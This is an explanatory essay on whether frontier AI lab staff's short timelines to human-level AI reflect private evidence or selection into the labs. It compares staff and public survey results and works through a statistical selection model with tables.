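# Do short AI timelines at frontier labs reflect private evidence, or who chooses to work there?

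## What does it mean to say that selection confounds lab staff's forecasts?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their staff expect very capable AI sooner than most other people do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in surveys from August 2026, 91% of responding Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Staff may expect this because they know things about AI progress that the public does not, or because the labs attract, hire and keep people who expected it anyway.

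The difference affects how much someone can learn from such a forecast. Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab tells a friend that human-level AI will probably arrive within three years. The friend had put the chance at about one in five, and has no reason to doubt the engineer's honesty or competence. How much the friend should change that estimate depends on the engineer's reasons and, less obviously, on how the engineer came to work at the lab.

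A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, and a short timeline puts that milestone soon. "Human-level AI" usually means a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean much the same thing. Surveys often ask about something narrower, such as the Nobel-level discovery above or AI doing most of the respondent's own job. People who give different dates may have different milestones in mind, so comparing two groups requires asking both the same question.

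Many short timelines rest on a view about scaling, which means improving AI mainly by using more computing power, more data and larger models. A scaling believer expects scaling, with modest new ideas, to lead to human-level AI fairly soon. Someone can be a scaling believer without having worked at a lab, and selection is possible because some people held the belief before they applied.

### Four explanations of one answer

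Suppose an engineer named Ruth, who has worked at her lab for two years, answers "2029" to a survey question about when human-level AI will arrive. She could have reached that answer in at least four different ways.

Perhaps Ruth arrived with no strong view and changed her mind because of private evidence, meaning information about AI progress that lab staff have and the public does not. It could include the results of training runs, the behavior of unreleased models, or how much of the lab's own work the models already do. Labs say they have this advantage. In the research agenda for its in-house institute, Anthropic (2026) undertook to study AI's effects using "the information we can access from within a frontier lab". Some of what its staff see has since been published. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's model Claude working out its own method for an underspecified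 engineering problem, though with large gaps remaining in its judgement about which goals to pursue. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the hours worked by interactive AI agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1. Neither fact is private any longer, but staff experienced both before outsiders could read about them, and working with the agents every day may persuade staff in a way that reading the ratio would not.

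Or perhaps Ruth already believed in scaling at university, and what she saw at the lab made little difference. There are then three points at which selection could have affected who was surveyed. She may have applied because she thought human-level AI was close, while a classmate who thought it was a century away went into chip design (self-selection). The lab may have preferred her to other applicants partly because of her beliefs (hiring selection). And colleagues who doubted the short timeline may have left at a higher rate than those who shared it, so the survey included Ruth but not those who had left (selective attrition).

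None of this requires a lab to set out to build a workforce of believers. The economist Eric Van den Steen modelled how firms come to have shared beliefs in general. Van den Steen (2001), in *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, defined a manager's vision as a very strong belief about the right course for the firm, and showed that it shapes what the organization believes through sorting in the labour market. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, derived such beliefs, often unintended, from screening by the employer, self-sorting by employees and joint learning that the manager directs. In that model the shared belief is stronger where the manager has strong beliefs and employees make important decisions, and it survives turnover. These are theoretical results about firms, with no data from AI labs in them, but frontier labs look like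 the sort of firm they describe. The founders of Anthropic, for instance, told every potential applicant in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* that they started the company because AI's impact might rival that of the industrial revolution and could begin "perhaps in the coming decade". (The one interview filter on attitudes in recent news concerns something else: Anthropic asks candidates about money, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, because its chief executive worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons.)

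In a third history, Ruth arrives undecided and changes her mind for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Everyone at lunch talks as if 2029 were settled. Her shares will be worth far more if they are right, and being the only doubter on a team is unpleasant. This is influence after joining, a change in belief that comes from colleagues, culture or financial interest. In practice it overlaps with private evidence. In Van den Steen's joint learning, staff really do learn from experience, but somebody with strong beliefs chose what experience they would get. Ruth might struggle to say how much of her change of mind came from the experiments and how much from her colleagues.

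The remaining possibility is selection on judgement. In this case, Ruth already believed in scaling when she joined, because she had read the public evidence better than most people. She noticed early how steadily models improved as they grew, and drew the right conclusion. If labs attract people like her, their shared view is informative even though they know no secrets and the labs selected them for that view. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a careers-advice organization's review of forecasts, combines several of these ideas in assessing the leaders of AI companies. It calls them obviously "selected to be bullish" and notes their interest in hype and fundraising. But it also credits them with the best view of coming systems, and with having been among the most right about recent progress, if too optimistic.

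Ruth's survey answer is "2029" in every case, but the histories differ in when she formed her view and whether it responds to evidence. If she formed it after joining the lab, private evidence or her colleagues' influence could explain it. If she formed it before, ordinary selection or selection on judgement could. Asking staff when they formed their views would therefore narrow the explanations, but it would not show whether those views respond to evidence. Selective attrition makes even the timing harder to interpret, because doubters can leave over opinions they formed at the lab. The explanations can also all be partly true of the same person.

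A confound is a factor that could produce the same pattern as the explanation being tested. Here the pattern is a workforce with short timelines, and the explanation is private evidence. If selection confounds the forecasts, the workforce would have much the same timelines without any private evidence, because of who chooses to work at the labs. This does not mean the forecasts are wrong.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that lab staff would say "within three years" 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Ruth's statement is then three times as likely if it is true, so a friend who started at 20% should move to about 43%. Now suppose that the lab hires and keeps almost only believers, so that staff would say it 90% of the time if it were true and 85% of the time if it were false. The same statement should then move the friend from 20% to only about 21%. Asking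 additional colleagues helps less than one would hope, because they all passed through the same filter and would agree with Ruth in either case. If the lab instead selects for good judgement, agreement among staff is still substantial evidence, because good judges would have believed something else had the evidence pointed elsewhere.

One check is to compare lab staff's forecasts with those of outsiders who have comparable technical knowledge. But some of these outsiders do not work at a frontier lab because they doubt that human-level AI is near, so they are also a selected group, skewed toward longer timelines.

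### Why sincerity does not settle it

If Ruth means what she says, and has even arranged her career around it, that is evidence against the theory that she is talking up her shares. But it is very little evidence against selection, because selection works on sincere people too.

*Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) gives the reason in a general form. Suppose people start with different beliefs about which course of action will succeed, and each chooses the one that looks most likely to work. A person is then more likely to choose an action whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated, because overestimating an action's chances makes them more likely to choose it. People in the model therefore end up too optimistic about what they have chosen to do, even though none of them lies or reasons badly.

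*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes the same effect in terms of estimation errors. Suppose several options each have a true value of zero, and the estimate of each is off by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest is too high on average, because a positive error helps make it the highest. With three independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by about 0.85 on average. If Ruth once compared three fields by how close each seemed to a breakthrough and went into the one that seemed closest, she probably overestimated how close it was, however careful she was. She could in principle correct for this by lowering her estimate, but she would first have to see that her choice of career is a reason to do so.

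Working at a lab for a modest salary, or giving up a safe academic post to go there, is therefore good evidence that someone has strong convictions, but poor evidence of why they hold them.

### Where the argument came from

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, applied this idea to AI forecasts in the 2010s. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* says that a person's timeline depends partly on knowledge and partly on other, somewhat independent things, such as general optimism and an understanding of technological history. Optimists about AI seem more likely to enter the field, and AI researchers who think human-level intelligence is feasible soon seem more likely to work on AGI. Experts' forecasts should then be earlier than those of random people who became equally well informed, and AGI researchers' forecasts should be earlier still. AI Impacts limited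 the claim to forecasts that rest on personal judgement, rather than on explicit procedures that can be checked for such biases, but thought that most AI forecasts depended heavily on judgement.

Its evidence came from a collection of predictions known as the MIRI dataset, after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The median AGI researcher in the dataset was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers were more optimistic than people outside the field, and futurists were slightly more optimistic than AGI researchers, though the samples were small and ambiguous. The result for futurists doesn't quite fit the idea that knowledge explains the ordering, since futurists presumably knew less about the technology than the people building it. But the dataset held only six statements by futurists since 2000,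 too few to rely on.

AI Impacts then took the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on the bias. The gap was about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. It reasoned that selection could account for the whole gap at most, because other things could also push the more optimistic group toward early dates, such as wishful thinking, self-serving bias and the planning fallacy (the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take), while few things would push the other way. Excessive pessimism among those who stayed out should explain part of the gap, but only a small part, because they far outnumber those who joined. For example, if a tenth of a population expects AI in 30 years and the average over everyone is 50, the other nine tenths average only about 52.

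AI Impacts partly acknowledged a weak point here when it wrote that expertise "could go either way". If knowing the work closely makes people more aware of the obstacles, expertise would lengthen experts' timelines and hide some of the selection, so the true bias could be larger than the gap. If it shows them that progress is faster than it looks from outside, the bias could be much smaller, or absent. AI Impacts conceded that it was hard to exclude expertise as the explanation of the differences, and added that if bias was not the cause, one group probably had additional information, which would be worth investigating. That is the private-evidence explanation, and the dataset could not distinguish it from selection.

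### Who gets heard

AI Impacts made a further point that bears on Ruth. When optimists sort into one group, a listener is misled only if some groups make more than their share of the predictions. Some groups did make more, since 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular.

Within each group, selection also affects whose forecasts become public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates reach the public more often than late ones. People who expect human-level AI in ten years are more worried or excited about it than people who expect it in a hundred, so they talk about it more, and publishers prefer what they have to say. People also tend to state views they think others do not hold, although this favors very late dates as well as very early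 ones. Finally, forecasts that something will not happen are easily lost. If ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the others will not, so a reader who collects predictions from the books will find only early ones.

AI Impacts thinks surveys should suffer much less from this bias. Answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, most people decide whether to take part before they see the question, and a larger share of those asked will reply than would volunteer a prediction in public. The difference between public statements and surveys is therefore a rough measure of the bias, which AI Impacts put at less than a decade in the median forecast. Interviews, essays and posts by lab staff probably make the workforce look more certain of a short timeline than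 it is. A staff survey would remove most of that distortion, but it would not correct for selection into the lab.

The two-decade gap can't be used to estimate the gap today. AI Impacts (2015) last revised its page on publication bias in September 2017, before large language models changed expectations. The "AGI researchers" in the MIRI dataset were a handful of people making public predictions, whereas today's frontier labs are large companies. Later surveys have far more respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023 and tested for bias in who took part.

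## How much sooner do lab staff expect advanced AI than other people?

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its own staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions about AI. Sacher and colleagues analyzed the answers to learn why people disagree so much about AI's economic effects. They chose Anthropic's staff because these people build and use frontier AI every day. The two groups agreed about the present but disagreed sharply about the next four years.

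Park (2026) describes the survey's method in the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. Respondents saw eight tasks, ranging from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They judged when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for that. Staff and the public gave similar answers about today's AI, but their answers about a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 were 52 percentage points apart (91% for staff and 39% for the public).

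The gap is nearly as wide when people think about their own jobs. When Anthropic asked what share of their working time AI could cover by 2030, staff gave a mean of 75% and employed US adults a mean of 28%. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. This comparison is looser than the Nobel one because people at an AI company mostly work at a computer, while US workers include nurses, roofers and cooks. Some of the 47-point difference would therefore remain even if both groups held identical views about AI. Everyone who answered the Nobel question was forecasting the same thing, although they may have set the bar for "Nobel-level" differently.

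Anthropic's report also gives growth rates, though no respondent forecast them. Sacher and colleagues calculated them by running each respondent's answers through Anthropic's economic model, which takes as inputs beliefs about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and how quickly displaced workers will find new jobs. The median US adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. An economy doubles in about thirteen years at 5.4% annual growth and in about four and a half at 17.1%.

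Beliefs about time savings contribute most to the difference between those two rates. On tasks that suit AI, 59% of Anthropic staff say it already cuts the time needed by at least three quarters, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

People who forecast growth directly give much lower figures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked five groups how fast they expected the US economy to grow. The median answer for the years to 2030 was about 2.5% a year in every group, including the general public and employees of AI companies. The samples were different, and a five-year average is not the same as growth in 2030 itself. Still, the 5.4% attributed to Americans in Anthropic's sample would probably surprise many of them. That rate is higher than in the "substantial" scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, in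 which AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030 and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. The 17.1% is best treated as a summary of what staff believe about AI's abilities and use, with the model's assumptions built in.

### An internal poll and a public panel

The survey polled staff and the public differently. The staff survey was an internal opinion poll, open from August 9 to 12, with answers from every department and no weighting. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the public between August 11 and 23, using an online panel that people join by choice. It weighted the answers to match US adults by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education, region and household income. Half of the public respondents answered about 2027 instead of 2030, so the 39% is based on roughly half of the 10,980, which is still enough people that sampling error matters little here. Sacher and colleagues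 acknowledge that an online panel misses adults who do not use the internet, and that weighting may not correct for every difference between people who join panels and people who don't.

Between 12% and 21% of US adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers from each question's results. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". This difference could have distorted the comparison, but not by enough to remove the gap. Suppose 21% of the public, the highest share for any question, chose "don't know" on the Nobel question. If none of them really expected the discovery by 2030, the public figure would fall from 39% to 31%. If all of them did, it would rise to 52%, still 39 points below staff.

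Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 US adults in late September. The implied growth rate rose only slightly, from 5.4% to 5.6%. The largest change was on the Nobel question, where the share expecting the discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. Public opinion on this can evidently shift in a month, so staff and public answers should be compared from about the same time, as the August ones were.

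The staff figure is harder to check. The 1,334 respondents chose to answer, and people who follow AI forecasts closely may be more likely to fill in a poll about them. If, hypothetically, half the workforce had answered and the other half shared the public's views, the true staff figure would be 65%. Even under that extreme assumption, the gap between staff and the public would be 26 points. Staff were also answering their employer on a subject that includes the prospects of its own product. Anthropic stresses in its report that their answers are not the company's plans or official forecasts.

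To separate selection from private evidence, it would help most to know how long staff had worked at Anthropic, what they did there and what they expected before they joined. None of the report's four key findings divides staff in any of these ways. If people in their first month already gave the same answers as everyone else, private evidence and influence after joining could explain little of the gap. If optimism rose with time at the company, either could be the cause, or doubters could be leaving. Anthropic has collected some of this information before. Its *Claude at Work Survey* included questions about when staff started, which team they were on, how their role divided between research and engineering, and how much they recalled using AI twelve months earlier. Recalling their timelines from before they joined would be no harder, though staff might remember them as more accurate than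 they were.

### Does experience explain the gap?

Sacher and colleagues think lab staff and the public differ mainly in what they have seen AI do. Part of their argument is that in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the relationship is about equally steep. The researchers infer that the two groups do not have different theories of the labour market.

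Wilmers and colleagues followed individual Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. People who work this way have reasons to expect rapid change that occasional chatbot users don't have.

But the argument from unemployment shows only that the groups reason alike about jobs once they have decided how capable AI will be. It doesn't explain why they expect different levels of capability. If Anthropic had simply hired people who already expected rapid progress, and working there had changed nobody's mind, the relationship between expected capability and expected unemployment could be just as similar in the two groups.

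A better clue is that lab staff and the public rate today's AI about equally. If staff were more optimistic mainly because they had used stronger, unreleased models, one would expect them to rate current AI more highly than the public does. Most of the disagreement must therefore concern how fast AI will improve from here. Someone who believes in scaling and a skeptic could disagree in this way after reading the same public record. So could an outsider and an employee who had seen private evidence about the rate of progress, such as early results from the next training run. The pattern therefore counts against the simple explanation that staff have seen a better AI than everyone else, but not against the other explanations. Even this conclusion assumes that the public has a reasonable idea of what current AI can do, because if many people overrate the chatbots they use, the agreement is partly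 a coincidence.

### Informed outsiders

US adults are a poor control group because they differ from Anthropic's staff in education, occupation and interest in AI, as well as in access to a lab. The 52-point gap may therefore mostly reflect how closely people follow the technology. A fairer comparison is with outsiders who have comparable technical knowledge ("informed outsiders").

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that comes close to comparing lab staff with other people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the survey round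 that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

In that wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it could cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 if AGI arrives before 2100. The median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047. Without assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the typical expert's chance of AGI by 2039 is nearer 20% than 25%.

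The panel's median of 2050 seems much later than Anthropic staff expect, but the milestones are very different. A person could consistently expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and AGI to arrive in 2045, because AI could make the discovery while remaining worse than good accountants, editors and lawyers at parts of their jobs. Staff's answers about their own jobs are closer to the institute's question. If AI can do 80% of the work of people at an AI company by 2030, two more decades seems a long time for it to take to do the rest of office work. Staff therefore probably expect this kind of AGI sooner than the panel does, but we can't tell from the two surveys how much sooner.

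The panel does expect continued progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long each would take a human expert. The median expert expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Experts and superforecasters also raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, on a scale whose top level, 10, is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's forecast hardly changed. Superforecasters are chosen for their forecasting record rather than where they work, so published evidence is the most likely reason for their shift.

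The panel's experts include people from industry, but the institute's medians pool them with everyone else. Karger and colleagues' survey allows a comparison between industry staff and informed outsiders. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 27 employees of AI companies, 69 economists, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They drew the company employees at random from the research and engineering staff of firms behind leading models and of well-funded AI startups, so not all of the 27 worked at what is usually called a frontier lab.

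These groups agree on 2.5% growth but may still have different AI timelines, since an engineer may expect astonishing AI in 2030 and still think that companies will take years to use it. The probabilities that respondents gave to three scenarios for 2030 show their views on AI itself more clearly. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching them on cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario 14% on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Karger and colleagues grouped the company employees with the policy researchers as "AI experts". The middle half of that group gave the scenario between 5% and 20%, so at most a quarter, about 13 people, went above 20%. Even if all 13 worked for AI companies, about half of the company employees gave it 20% or less.

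That falls far short of a workforce convinced that AI will advance rapidly. It is the best available hint that the gap narrows when lab staff and informed outsiders answer the same detailed questions, but the sample is very small and unusual. Of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues invited, 147 finished the survey, or 3%. It took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, which is unlikely to attract many engineers at a frontier lab, and those who took part may have been more interested in economics or forecasting than their colleagues. Karger and colleagues reweighted only the economists' answers, and warn that the results for the other groups describe the people they recruited and not the wider populations. The rapid scenario also requires very capable robots, and someone optimistic about scaling might have no strong view on robotics.

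### What wording and self-selection can do

An older and much larger survey, done by Grace and colleagues in 2023, shows how much a timeline can depend on the question. They asked some published AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation more or less consists of tasks, so the answers should have been close, but the second forecast reached 50% only in 2116. This 69-year gap is more than three times the two-decade gap that AI Impacts once found between AGI researchers and other AI researchers.

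The format of the question also affected the answers. Some respondents named the year by which they thought the milestone had a 50% chance of happening, and others gave its probability by fixed years. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Comparing lab staff with outsiders could therefore create or hide a gap of many years if the two groups were asked in different formats.

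These forecasts are also out of date. Researchers answering the same question about tasks forecast 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, a shift of 13 years in a little over a year, and three years of progress have followed. It would be unfair to compare the 2023 forecast with what Anthropic's staff thought in August 2026 and attribute the difference to the lab.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the entrants in a competition to predict that year's progress. They gave timelines for machines that beat human workers at every task, defined as in the 2023 survey. Half expected such machines by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Their median was 17 years earlier than the published researchers' median, though they may have answered later, after seeing more progress. About three quarters claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those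 had five years or less. Some may have worked at labs, but all of them had chosen to enter a contest about AI progress, and that was enough to assemble a group with very short timelines.

### Which comparisons are like with like

| Source | Who answered | When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacher and colleagues | 1,334 Anthropic staff; 10,980 US adults (half of them about 2030) | August 2026 | Will AI be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | Staff 91%, public 39% |
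| Sacher and colleagues | Anthropic staff; employed US adults | August 2026 | What share of your own work could AI do by 2030? | Means of 75% and 28% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts; superforecasters | April–May 2026 | When will AGI exist, if it does before 2100? | Medians of 2050 and 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts; superforecasters; public | April–May 2026 | When will AI succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks? | Medians of 2030, 2028 and 2037 |
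| Karger and colleagues | 27 AI company employees; 69 economists; 25 policy researchers; 38 superforecasters; 401 members of the public | October 2025–February 2026 | How fast will the US economy grow to 2030? | About 2.5% a year in every group |
| Grace and colleagues | Part of a sample of 2,778 published AI researchers | October 2023 | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply? | 50% chance by 2047 |
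| Epoch AI | Entrants in a forecasting competition | For a contest on 2025 | The same milestone as in the row above | Half expected it by 2030 |

Anthropic's Nobel question was put to both groups in the same words and at about the same time, and many people answered it. However, the two groups differ in many ways besides where they work. Karger and colleagues put identical questions to staff and to informed outsiders, who are a closer match, but they had only 27 staff and could easily have missed a large difference.

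The forecasts of the institute's experts and superforecasters can also be compared with each other, and they largely agree. The superforecasters, who were chosen for accuracy rather than knowledge of AI, gave slightly earlier dates. Technical knowledge alone does not seem to produce very short timelines, so if lab staff expect the same milestone much earlier than this panel does, the reason must be something about the labs or the people who join them.

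Anthropic's 91% and the institute's 2050 cover different people and different milestones, so comparing them can't show how much sooner lab staff expect advanced AI. A proper measurement would ask many lab staff and many informed outsiders the same question in the same month. The question could use the institute's definition of AGI, and Anthropic could add it to the staff poll it already runs.

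## How large a gap could selection produce without any private evidence?

Suppose someone ran that survey and found that people qualified to work at a frontier lab typically expect human-level AI in 20 years, while lab staff typically expect it in 5. Selection alone could produce some of that fourfold difference, and a simple model gives a sense of how much. The model's inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured the real values, and the result depends heavily on some of them.

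### A model in which nobody learns anything

The model covers everyone with the skills to work at a lab, including those who already do. Each person has a forecast of the number of years until human-level AI. These forecasts are lopsided, since nobody can sensibly answer less than zero but a few people will answer 100 or 200. The model therefore uses the natural logarithm of the forecast, which makes the step from 5 years to 10 the same size as the step from 50 to 100. It assumes that these logarithms follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation, σ, of 1, and that the median forecast is 20 years. About two thirds of qualified people then answer between 7 and 54 years, and about one in twelve answers 5 years or less.

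Each person also has a score that combines everything that decides whether they join a lab, including their own interest and the lab's preferences among applicants. The scores too follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the 10% of people with the highest scores join. The correlation between having a short timeline and having a high score is ρ. When ρ is 0, timelines are unrelated to who joins, and when ρ is 1, the people who join are exactly the 10% with the shortest timelines. Nobody in the model changes their timeline after joining.

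The typical staff forecast depends on the average score of those who join, the top 10% of a standard normal distribution. Their scores lie above 1.282, so their average is the integral of xφ(x) from 1.282 upward, divided by 0.10, where φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at x. Because the derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x), the integral equals φ(1.282), which is 0.1755. Dividing by 0.10 gives an average score of 1.755. Statisticians call this ratio of the curve's height to the area above the threshold the inverse Mills ratio.

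Animal breeders do the same calculation, and the University of New England works through the 10% case in its teaching slides with these very numbers. A breeder who keeps the best tenth of a herd chooses them by a trait that can be measured, but wants to improve the genes behind it, and the two are only partly correlated. Lecture notes from the University of Washington (2020) give the resulting formula: the improvement equals the intensity of selection (here 1.755), times the correlation, times the spread of the thing one wants to change. At the labs, selection works on the score, and timelines move with it to the extent that the two are correlated. The average log forecast of staff is therefore lower than that of all qualified people by 1.755 × ρ × σ. Converted back into years:

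typical staff forecast = 20 × e^(−1.755ρσ)

"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting back. A few people who say 200 years affect it much less than they would an ordinary average.

### How strong would the selection have to be?

With σ at 1, the typical staff forecast is about 11.8 years if ρ is 0.3, 8.3 years if ρ is 0.5, and 3.5 years if ρ is 1. For the typical forecast to be 5 years without any private evidence, ρ would have to be ln(20/5)/1.755, or about 0.79.

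The size of ρ is easier to judge when converted into chances of joining a lab. When ρ is 0.5, a qualified person who says 5 years has about a 25% chance of joining and one who says 20 years has about a 7% chance, so the first is three to four times as likely to join. When ρ is 0.79, the chances are 38% and a little under 2%, and the first person is about 21 times as likely to join. The smaller ratio is easy to believe for companies whose stated purpose is to build very capable AI, but a ratio of 21 is hard to believe, given how much pay, location, friends and performance in coding interviews must also affect who works there. If ρ is around 0.5, selection explains about 63% of the gap between 20 years and 5 on a log scale, and something else must explain the rest.

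The model also predicts how many staff should have long timelines. At ρ = 1, nobody at a lab would say more than 5.6 years, so a few employees with longer timelines would be enough to rule out perfect correlation. At ρ = 0.5, about 16% of staff would say more than 20 years, and at ρ = 0.79 only about 2% would. A lab could learn something about ρ by counting its staff with long timelines, although the count would miss any who had left or come round to their colleagues' view.

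People who stay out barely differ from the qualified population as a whole, because they outnumber staff nine to one. At ρ = 0.5, their typical estimate is 22 years. The difference slightly affects the result, since a survey of informed outsiders would exclude staff. If the 20-year figure came only from people who stayed out, a correlation of 0.71 would be enough to explain the gap.

### Changing the inputs

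The results depend heavily on how much qualified people disagree and what share of them join. This table shows how strong the correlation would have to be for selection to turn a median forecast of 20 years into a typical staff forecast of 5, using the University of Washington's selection intensities.

| Share who join | Intensity of selection | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.400 | Impossible | 0.99 | 0.66 |
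| 10% | 1.755 | Impossible | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 2.063 | Impossible | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 2.665 | Impossible | 0.52 | 0.35 |

At σ = 0.5, two thirds of qualified people answer between 12 and 33 years. Very short timelines are then so rare that even at a lab staffed by exactly the 1% with the shortest timelines, the typical answer would be 5.3 years. At σ = 1.5, two thirds answer between about 4 and 90 years, and quite ordinary selection is enough to produce the gap.

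Surveys exaggerate σ because some respondents have a different milestone in mind and some have hardly thought about the question. This noise widens the spread of answers but doesn't affect who joins a lab, so it raises σ and lowers ρ. Combining σ from a noisy survey with a separate guess at ρ would therefore overestimate the gap that selection can produce.

The share who join depends on who counts as qualified. If that means only people who have recently trained large language models, the labs might employ half of them. The selection intensity is then 0.798, and even a perfect correlation would lower the typical staff forecast only to 9 years. The comparison group could instead be all adults, hardly any of whom work at a frontier lab. A table in Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix* gives an intensity of 3.960 when one in ten thousand is selected. At that intensity, a correlation of about 0.4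 would produce the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public on the Nobel question, if beliefs about AI are normally distributed among US adults. So a large gap between staff and the general public is weak evidence that staff have private evidence. It would be much harder for selection to produce the same gap between staff and a small group of close peers.

AI Impacts estimated selection bias from the other direction, using the gaps it observed between groups as an upper limit. The two approaches complement each other, because an upper limit of two decades isn't very informative unless we also know whether a plausible amount of selection could produce a gap that large.

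### Dividing the gap into three parts

In reality, people change their minds at work, and some leave. On a logarithmic scale, the gap divides into three parts that add up exactly. The difference before joining is between the views of all qualified people and those of everyone who joined, at the time they joined. The change after joining is the average change in view among everyone who joined, including those who later left. The effect of departures is the difference between the present views of everyone who ever joined and those of the people still there.

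Suppose staff typically gave timelines of 8 years before joining and give 5 now, nobody has left, and other qualified people have said 20 throughout. The whole gap is ln(20/5), or 1.386. Of that, ln(20/8), or 0.916, existed before they joined, which would require a ρ of about 0.52 in the model above. The remaining ln(8/5), or 0.470, is about 34% of the gap and came from staff changing their minds, which mixes the effects of private evidence and influence after joining.

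Departures can produce the same poll results as a change in the average view. Suppose instead that everyone said 8 years on arrival, then half moved to 5 years and stayed, while the other half moved to 12.8 years and left. A poll of the remaining staff would again find 8 years then and 5 years now. But the two moves are equal and opposite on a logarithmic scale, so the average view of everyone who joined did not change. The third of the gap that looked like learning would be entirely due to departures, which only someone who had followed the leavers could detect.

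A simpler problem is that forecasts given as a number of years from now depend on when they were made. A person who said "8 years" three years ago and says "5 years" today has named the same year both times. Researchers should therefore ask for calendar years and count all of them from the same day.

Staff may have really changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the lab, because public evidence has been shortening timelines outside the labs too, as the 2022 and 2023 surveys of published AI researchers showed. If qualified outsiders said 32 years when staff said 8, and now say 20 when staff say 5, the gap has stayed fourfold. In that case, joining did not widen the gap, even though every staff member can truthfully report having changed their mind since arriving. Measuring the effect of joining therefore requires comparing how much staff changed with how much similar people who did not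 join changed.

### How much weight should a staff forecast keep?

An outsider with a 20-year timeline who learns that staff have a 5-year timeline has to decide how much to shorten their own. In the simple version of the example, the staff's timelines fell from 8 years to 5, nobody left, and outsiders' timelines did not change. If the outsider also trusts the staff's honesty and would interpret any private evidence as they do, how much to adjust depends on why people with short timelines were drawn to the lab and what changed their minds once they were there.

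| | Private evidence changed their minds | Influence after joining changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperament drew them to the lab | Move from 20 to 12.5 years | Stay at 20 years |
| Selection on judgement drew them | Move from 20 to 5 years | Move from 20 to 8 years |

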